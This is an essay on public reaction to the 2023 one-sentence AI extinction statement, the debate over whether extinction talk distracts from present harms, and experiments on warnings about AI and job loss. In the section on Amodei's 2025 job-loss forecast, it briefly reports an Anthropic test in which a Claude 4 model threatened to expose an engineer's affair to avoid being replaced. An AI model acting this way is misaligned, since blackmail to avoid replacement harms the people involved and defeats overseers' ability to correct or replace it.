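On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Most Americans who were shown the sentence in polls agreed with it. Critics replied that talk of extinction draws concern away from the harm AI is already doing, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Experiments on newspaper-style headlines have since found little support for this claim among individual readers. But many of the critics were more worried about governments and funders, whose actions a survey experiment can't test.

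### One claim and many signatures

The sentence is 22 words long and doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone, how likely this is, or what governments should do about it. It presents a problem and ranks it among other problems, while most framing also offers a cause and a remedy.

The organisers explained the statement's brevity in a preamble that, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted, was more than twice as long. They wrote that people were discussing many risks from AI but could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, an announcement posted the same day, expressed the hope of bringing extinction "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme. So the aim was partly to make the subject respectable. Brevity probably also helped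 attract signatures, since people who disagreed about dates and policies could all sign a sentence that mentioned neither.

The one-sentence statement drew its authority from the people who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who wrote the standard textbooks on AI also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. No leader of Meta signed. Audiences judge a speaker's credibility on knowledge and honesty. The company heads clearly knew about AI, but they were also selling it, and critics soon asked why they would warn the public about their own products.

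The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gave people something familiar to measure the risk of extinction from AI against. AI had caused no disaster on that scale, but in May 2023 everyone could remember a pandemic, and people had associated nuclear war with the end of the world for decades. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made the comparison explicit in the press release, where he recalled the atomic scientists and pointed out that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. The release's headline went further than the statement by putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had only asked for it to be a priority alongside nuclear war.

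Hendrycks also mentioned misinformation, malicious use and other immediate risks, and the press release called it crucial to address the harm people were already feeling. But the widely quoted sentence did not include these remarks.

The statement received plenty of press coverage. By July, according to Price and Connelly (2023) in *Nature and the Machines*, the question of extinction had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the statement, because it followed several other prominent events that spring. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and Hinton had left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. The coverage doesn't seem to have led many people to look the subject up, since searches for "AI extinction"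 stayed very low. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the statement as an example of the kind of much-publicised warning that won't build a popular movement.

### Who agreed and who didn't

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often polls the public about AI, surveyed Americans about the statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, within four days of its release. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote the report, used answers from 2,407 adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and adjusted the results to match the US population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When they asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

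Later surveys with the same wording have produced very different figures. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a YouGov poll of July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. In their own survey, 93% of 89 people at a Harvard talk about extinction agreed before it began, which isn't surprising because they had chosen to attend. The low figure for undergraduates fits Elsey and Moss's earlier finding that disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24, although they estimated that a majority of even that group supported the statement.

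Agreement with the statement seems to have had little to do with worry. Rethink Priorities asked people in April and again in June how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. In June, 68% worried "only a little bit" or less. The share who didn't worry at all had fallen from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" had risen from 21% to 24%. Elsey and Moss calculated a 52% chance that a random person from June would be more worried than a random person from April, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no change. Many respondents probably hadn't heard of the statement by then, so this is a weak test of the statement's effect. But Hinton also left Google between the two surveys, and everyday worry still hardly changed.

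Elsey and Moss also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, but a few very high answers pulled it up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would have said exactly zero. These numbers are hard to take literally. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American gave extinction from any cause a 5% chance this century, and AI alone can't be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined. In Rethink Priorities' own April survey, which offered verbal options instead of percentages, 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely". People apparently have a rough sense of whether the danger is real, and the number they give depends on how the question is asked.

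To find out why a minority rejected the statement, Moss and his colleagues asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, each of whom could give more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 people |
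|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many of the people who put other problems first were reacting to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and another that AI was nothing compared with wars or pandemics. Others brought up climate change, which the statement had left out. Younger people were much more likely than older people to say other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%), which may help explain why they agreed less with the statement in the first survey.

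Moss concluded that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, either because people care strongly about those threats or because the comparison seems absurd to them, but he did not claim that it had. Someone may deny that AI is as bad as nuclear war and still consider it a serious danger and want strict laws about it. The word "alongside" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that AI is equally important, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it should be somewhere on the list. Moss also suggested that without the comparison, people might think the warning was about a lesser problem, such as job loss. This survey couldn't detect any such benefit. Testing whether the comparison helps or hurts would require showing one group the full sentence and another group only the first half.

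Readers of the post disagreed about whether the statement should have mentioned climate change. One thought leaving it out made the statement seem right-wing. Another expected that including it would annoy both people on the right, who dislike the subject, and people on the left, who would think it belittled climate change. Moss replied that nobody knew the direction or the size of the effect. In separate polling in Britain, Rethink Priorities found that the public was much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate, so a campaigner who compares AI to either is asking people to worry about AI much more than they do.

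In the odder "not yet" answers, many people treated AI's inability to cause extinction in 2023 as sufficient reason to ignore the possibility, without mentioning how fast AI was improving or how long preparation might take. One wrote that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that humanity was still here 39 years later. This objection depends on AI's current abilities, so we expect it to weaken as the systems improve. The belief that "AI will always rely on humans" could last longer, because it is about the nature of machines.

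Only about one in thirty-five opponents dismissed the statement as science fiction, although campaigners had often worried about that reaction. People do not always give their real reasons, and someone who finds the whole idea silly may prefer to write that climate change is more urgent. Even so, a campaigner who spent the summer of 2023 trying not to sound like science fiction would have been addressing an objection that few opponents raised.

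### The charge of distraction

The most common public objection, that other problems were more pressing, also appeared in an essay on the website fast.ai the day after the statement. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why the signatories had singled out extinction when AI posed other serious risks. It argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that in May 2023 the pandemic was continuing, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. If the signatories really thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the essay argued, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Because they were not doing this, it concluded that the danger was presumably not that close.

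The executives could have replied that a danger ten or twenty years away may need work now. But the essay pointed to a real weakness in the statement, which says how high a priority the risk of extinction should be but not when extinction might happen.

In June 2023 *Nature* made a stronger accusation in an editorial entitled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial as arguing that doomsday stories do damage in two ways. They make AI sound immensely powerful, which encourages countries to race for it, attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also let a small group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of the risks, while the people AI already harms go unheard.

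Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, make the charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list of present harms includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. Many of the harms involve work, such as wage theft through software that manages workers, low pay for contractors who label disturbing material, and layoffs after which employers rehire people for less pay to correct a machine's output. Hanna and Bender think the Center for AI Safety's statement and AI companies' research papers "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also point to the summer of 2023, when AI companies met President Biden and made voluntary safety commitments that Hanna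 and Bender call toothless.

Hanna and Bender count job loss among the harms that talk of extinction distracts from. If they are right, a campaigner who warns of both dangers weakens her own warning about job loss, and every front-page story about the end of humanity reduces sympathy for laid-off workers or the chance of legislation to help them.

Hanna and Bender, however, warn both "the broader public and regulatory agencies" not to be taken in, and the charge of distraction could be true of one and false of the other. Voters may worry about wrongful arrests as much as ever while a legislative committee spends its only hearing on superintelligence. The argument in the *Nature* editorial hardly depends on public opinion, because the damage it describes comes mainly through companies and governments.

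Critics often added that the distraction suits AI companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called talk of extinction a diversion by people who were themselves putting money into AI. This is possible, but if such talk were simply good for business, we'd expect Meta to have joined in. Instead, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, publicly argued, like the critics, that speculative predictions should not crowd out current problems.

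The charge has persisted. In May 2026, the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab reported that Bender had told the BBC the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (*AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

### Whether people can worry about both

Price and Connelly, who had each directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or worked closely with it, replied to *Nature* within weeks. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, "as though we had to stop walking to chew gum". They also argued that the two kinds of risk are connected. If algorithms that keep people on their phones are worsening a mental health crisis, society will be less able to deal with every other threat. And some near-term dangers, such as terrorists using a language model to help build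 a weapon, are noticed only because somebody is watching the most advanced systems.

Price and Connelly's other complaint was about the burden of proof. Under Price's rule about disasters, extinction is safe to ignore only if it is extremely improbable. They illustrated the rule with the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Price and Connelly would want at least aviation's standard for a technology that might kill eight billion people, and they didn't believe the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to rule out the danger with such confidence.

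This is a good reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't answer the charge of distraction, because a risk can deserve attention and still take it from something else that deserves it. The remark about chewing gum is more relevant, but it is a psychological claim that needs evidence. The pandemic studies described earlier support that claim for worry but not for attention.

Others replied that the same work can reduce both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for *Time* that summer, that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Where this is true, there is less to disagree about, because a law that requires companies to test their systems before release protects job applicants as well as humanity as a whole. But some work does not reduce both kinds of harm. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased or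 abusive material from training data, which would be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited all participants through Prolific, in samples balanced for sex and political ideology.

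Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a few lines of text. A second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

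Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1 they rated what Hoes and Gilardi call capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that a person might give a high rating either because the outcome was probable or because it would be dreadful. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three scales.

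Whatever they had read, participants in Study 3 rated existential risks well below immediate harms on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. People already accept that the end of humanity would be terrible, but they doubt that it will happen, or at least that it will happen soon. A campaigner who wants to reduce that doubt would do better to explain how an AI system could come to threaten everyone than to describe the deaths more vividly.

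The impact ratings were still strangely close, since extinction would obviously be worse than biased hiring software. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, because it leaves little room above a harm that people already consider serious. The result also fits Slovic's idea of psychic numbing. The ten-year limit in the likelihood question probably lowered the ratings for extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 15% chance by 2100, like the median respondent in Rethink Priorities' poll, could reasonably think it very unlikely by 2034.

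To test the distraction hypothesis, Hoes and Gilardi estimated how much the existential-risk headlines changed each rating. The table gives the change in points on the scale. A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at that threshold chance alone would make three or four of them look significant. The adjusted P-values correct for this.

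| Rating | Study and scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
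| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risks more believable, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but six of the seven estimates went up. Only one of these rises, in Study 1, is significant after adjustment, which is too little evidence to conclude that a warning about extinction makes people more worried about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi claim only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

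The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is what the critics would have predicted. People who have just read about the end of humanity may well find a biased algorithm less significant by comparison. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, which isn't enough reason to dismiss the result. A better reason to doubt it is that the effect didn't appear in Study 3, which was larger and had every participant rate all the statements instead of one chosen at random. Judging by its reported P-value, Study 3 makes a fall of more than about a fifth of a point unlikely. But the two estimates are half a point apart, which is more than we'd normally expect from chance. This may be because Study 2 included Britons and Study 3 didn't, or because rating one statement alone is a different task from rating several together. Until somebody repeats the British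 half of Study 2, it is reasonable to believe, though not with certainty, that the headlines have little or no effect on how bad present harms seem.

Hoes and Gilardi write that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks, which goes slightly beyond their data. They measured what people believed AI would do and how much it would matter, which is not quite the same as worry. They also name job loss among the most pressing immediate harms, but the coefficients they report combine it with bias and misinformation. Their finding that existential warnings don't reduce concern about immediate harms may therefore hold for jobs in particular, or it may be an average of effects that differ from harm to harm.

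*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment published in *Science Communication*, measured a broader reaction. Participants in a nationally representative online survey read a text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box, then gave their opinions on developing, funding and banning it. Those who read about progress supported AI more. Some participants also saw a picture of a virtual assistant, a personal robot or a menacing AI from a film, but the pictures made no difference. The Pew respondents who mentioned *The Terminator* may have got their idea of a dangerous AI from films, but in this experiment a single picture of a film AI didn't turn people against the technology.

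The two results are compatible. A text can make people more or less favourable to AI as a whole, and a warning about one danger can make that danger more credible, without concern about one danger displacing concern about another. If anything, a general shift against AI would raise concern about all its harms, which could explain why most of Hoes and Gilardi's estimates for immediate harms are positive. The *Science Communication* experiment can't confirm this, because its frightening text was about AI in general and did not compare extinction with job loss.

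In both experiments, people read what the researchers gave them and answered immediately. Outside a survey, people have limited time and choose what to read, so an article about extinction could draw attention away from one about wage theft without changing what they think of either. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure this kind of distraction. Five headlines also cannot show how people respond to hearing the same warning every week for a year. They might get used to it, or they might come to see AI mainly as a threat to survival and lose interest in its smaller faults.

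### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, responded to the paper by admitting he had been wrong, though he said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among groups that lobby for new laws, and now thinks neither has happened. He believes campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are mostly unwilling to cooperate.

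Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional version of the charge more systematically. They reconstructed the critics' argument as the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. For each effect, they asked whether it had occurred, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

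Funding for generative AI did grow, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure. But Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have produced both the investment and the fear. Executives were prominent in the debate, as they are in most industries, although tobacco and energy companies had used their influence to play down risks. The evidence on legislation also went against the critics. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

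Funding for work on present harms also seems to have held up. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, more than twice its previous grant. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, while accepting that some trade-offs exist. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter calling for a pause.)

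Their case is stronger against the claim that present harms were ignored than against the claim that the statement reduced attention to them. If nobody had mentioned extinction, the executive order might have covered job displacement in more detail, or there might have been no order, and there is no way to test which. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still describe the question as contested. They accept that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but consider the effect of extinction warnings on public agendas, funding and regulators unresolved. They also cite other researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

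The critics' best example is probably the two-day AI safety summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they had chosen risks that needed international agreement, and that other bodies were already working on bias and job loss. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since a climate summit also concentrates on warming and leaves local air pollution to others. Discussing loss of control took time that ministers could have spent on hiring software, but without the fear of extinction they might not have met to discuss AI at all.

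## The 2025 warnings of white-collar job loss

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Almost exactly two years later he warned about jobs instead, this time with numbers and a time limit. He told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Most Americans already expected AI to destroy jobs, and by September 2026 more workers feared losing their own. But American unemployment was only 4.2% that June, and two large experiments suggest that warnings like Amodei's raise concern without making people much more willing to act.

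### Half of entry-level office jobs

The interview appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) on 28 May, so Amodei's forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. He expected the losses in technology, finance, law and consulting, mainly among people early in their careers. He wasn't predicting a recession. In one scenario he described, cancer is curable, the economy grows by 10% a year, the government balances its budget, and a fifth of people have no job. He gave no probabilities, and the article's forecast is only about what "could" happen.

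The article also described how the losses would happen. AI companies keep improving their models, while the government says little because it worries about falling behind China or frightening workers. Employers then notice how much they could save. They stop creating new jobs, stop filling vacant ones, and finally replace existing staff with agents, AI systems that carry out work on their own. If this is right, hiring would fall before layoffs began.

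Unlike the 2023 statement, Amodei's warning included a cause and remedies. He wanted companies and governments to warn people openly, teach workers to use AI, and brief members of Congress, most of whom Axios called "woefully uninformed". He also suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution.

The same article also mentioned a danger closer to extinction. Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models a week earlier, and in one test a model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it, then threatened to reveal the engineer's extramarital affair. An AI system that resists replacement is a small example of what people who warn about loss of control fear. Axios gave the test a few sentences and chose to emphasize job loss, putting a "white-collar bloodbath" in the headline. A single article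 doesn't prove much about journalists' preferences.

Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said that summer that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States, not only the junior ones. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and argued that companies usually hire more people when they become more productive. As a counterpoint to Amodei, Axios quoted an essay from the previous September by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman wrote that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. His point was that people whose trades disappear, or at least their descendants, end up better off.

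Politicians were slower to take up the warnings. Axios noted that President Trump had been quiet about the risk to jobs, but Steve Bannon, who had worked for him in his first term, predicted that it would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report in which his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. A month later Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies tell the Department of Labor about layoffs due to AI.

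These were exceptions. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues collected Facebook posts by party leaders in the United States, Germany and Italy from 2020 to November 2025, along with the main parties' most recent national election programmes. Very little of either was about AI and automation. The method probably undercounts these subjects somewhat, because it assigns each post to the topic with the most matching words, so a post about wages that mentions AI would count as a post about wages.

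### "Jobs" and "my job"

Amodei told Axios that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen". He may have been right that they didn't expect job losses so soon, but most people had believed for some time that AI threatened jobs. Pew had found this among American adults in August 2024. That autumn, 66% of the people Battiston and colleagues surveyed in their three countries expected AI to reduce employment, and 24% expected it to create jobs.

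Poll figures from after the interview look much the same. *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* (Ticong, 2025) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults from August 2025 in which 71% feared that AI would put people out of work permanently. The questions differ too much to tell whether opinion had shifted. By October 2026, Americans seemed to expect something very like Amodei's scenario of growth without jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by about 30 points on whether it would create more jobs.

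Far fewer people are afraid for themselves. Every August, Gallup asks workers whether they worry about several things "happening to you, personally, in the near future", including technology making their job obsolete. In 2023, 22% were worried about this (Gallup, 2023). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% now are, seven points more than a year earlier. The August 2026 poll included only 507 people with jobs (Gallup, 2026). If the 2025 sample was about as large, the true rise could be roughly 2 to 12 points, so worry has very likely grown, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

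In a February 2026 Gallup survey reported by LatestLY, about 18% of American workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. So about seven in ten adults fear that AI will put people out of work permanently, while about two or three in ten workers fear for their own jobs.

Part of this gap can be explained without psychology, because heavy job losses would still leave most workers employed. If AI put one worker in five out of a job, the top of Amodei's range, people who predicted heavy losses would be right, and so would the four in five workers who expected to keep their jobs. By that standard, 27% is not a low figure. The polls also differ in ways that widen the gap. Reuters/Ipsos set no time limit, while Gallup asked about the near future. Reuters/Ipsos also polled all adults, including pensioners, who have no jobs of their own to lose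 but may worry about other people's.

But people may also be too confident that their own jobs are safe. They know which parts of their work a computer would struggle with, such as calming an angry customer or remembering why the last manager changed the filing system. They know much less about what other people do, and can easily imagine a machine doing it. The Clearer Thinking survey found a similar gap between self and others for AI's effects in general.

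The groups with the most reason to worry about Amodei's forecast don't always worry. He was talking about office jobs that usually require a degree. But Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact*, a June 2026 poll of 1,533 Americans, found that nearly half of workers with a degree believed AI would help them and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less.

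Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a conference paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of economists. They surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They asked workers to estimate the percentage chance of losing their job within two years to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. The average answer was 20%, or 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among people who didn't.

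Workers' answers varied widely around these averages. Among workers who didn't use AI, 53% put the chance below 5%, as did 40% of those who used it. A minority with very high answers pulled the averages up. The average is also hard to take literally. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers gave themselves a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason in the next year, or about 24% over two years. If AI alone accounts for 20%, that leaves very little for all other causes, such as bankruptcies, recessions and disputes with managers.

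Hartley and colleagues found that among workers who used AI, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a fear of job loss 3.2 points higher, even when comparing people of similar age and education in the same broad occupation. Of the less fearful users, 48.5% used AI for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers learn AI can replace them when they watch it do the central part of their job, whereas drafting emails with it only shows them that it is useful. This is plausible, but the survey can't rule out that people who fear for their jobs use AI more to keep up.

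Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, pollsters at the American magazine The Argument, similarly argued that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see it in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. In their poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

If they are right, concern should be growing fastest among young people, who are looking for the entry-level jobs Amodei was talking about. It does seem to be growing. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, the largest rise in any age group. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, describes a similar trend in Pew's data and connects it with jobs. In another poll Berkowitz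 mentions, from August 2026, more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had.

That last figure may be the most important of these, because Pachur found that people judge risks by what happens to their family, friends and acquaintances. It doesn't show that AI took those jobs. Amazon, IBM, Verizon and other large companies have named AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025, but an employer may prefer that explanation to admitting that sales are poor. Whether the explanation is true hardly matters for its effect on attention and concern.

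### An experiment on the date

Amodei's forecast was more alarming than most partly because it predicted job losses so soon. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University had already tested whether nearness matters. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes their experiment, which drew on the theory of psychological distance. Menon and Zhang gave people a forecast, whereas GovAI had only varied the time frame in a question.

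A March 2024 survey experiment randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each text gave a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how confident they were, and rated how worried they were about job loss. They also gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody), limits on automation, and money for retraining.

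Forecasts with nearer dates generally raised concern no more than the one with the distant date. Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast and found them somewhat more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but no different in their views on policy. The groups also hardly changed their minds about when the losses would come, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), UC Merced's press release about the study.

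Oddly, the press release reports that only the most distant of the three dates, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than 2026. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. Even if only the 2060 group differed significantly from the control group, its level of worry may still have been very close to that of the other groups. With about 600 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the nearer dates.

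ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the worry was about losing jobs within the next decade. Someone who believed the forecast for 2060 would have little reason to worry more about job losses before 2034. A simpler explanation is that reading about AI and jobs reminds people of a danger they already believe in, and they pay little attention to the forecast year.

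The two nearer dates happen to match the two ends of Amodei's window. If his readers reacted like these participants, "one to five years" worried them little more than a mid-century forecast would have. But his readers may have reacted differently, because the participants read about unnamed experts, not the head of a company that builds the technology. Menon and Zhang point out that their study did not test the forecaster's credibility. Few people in March 2024 had seen AI do a colleague's work, so a forecast for 2030 may well sound more believable now.

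The result counts against the idea that job loss draws attention because it is near. If nearness were the reason, moving the danger 34 years closer should have made some visible difference. Something else would then have to explain why job loss draws more attention, perhaps that unemployment is familiar or easy to picture.

### A speech and a petition

Battiston and colleagues tested something closer to an election campaign. They ran their survey experiment in October and early November 2024, with 3,979 people in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. Before the experimental part, they asked participants factual questions and paid them for correct answers. Few did well, and only 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction rather than by following fixed rules or copying the human brain.

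Participants then read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician, or no speech. In the optimistic speech, the politician said automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote these technologies. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the effects uncertain and promised both to promote the technologies and to protect workers. All three speeches ended with the same hope for an economy "as humane as it is advanced". Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly to continue the survey.

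Next, Battiston and colleagues asked people whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and had them write down two arguments for their answer. They also presented three Change.org petitions, one matching each speech, and asked people which one, if any, they would sign. The table shows the effect of each speech in percentage points, compared with no speech.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
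|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

In the first two columns, the pessimistic speech had the effects a campaigner would hope for. Even without a speech, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene, and hearing a few pessimistic sentences about lost jobs raised this by 6.7 points. The increase varied a good deal by country, although Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar in all three. It was 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States, and only 2.7 in Germany, where it could easily be due to chance.

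People can want politicians to act without favouring any particular policy. All three speeches slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, even the optimistic one, in which the politician promised none of these. The pessimistic speech didn't increase support more than the others, except that its readers were more in favour of taxing robots than readers of the optimistic speech. Menon and Zhang had also found more concern without more support for specific policies, so this result doesn't seem limited to one survey.

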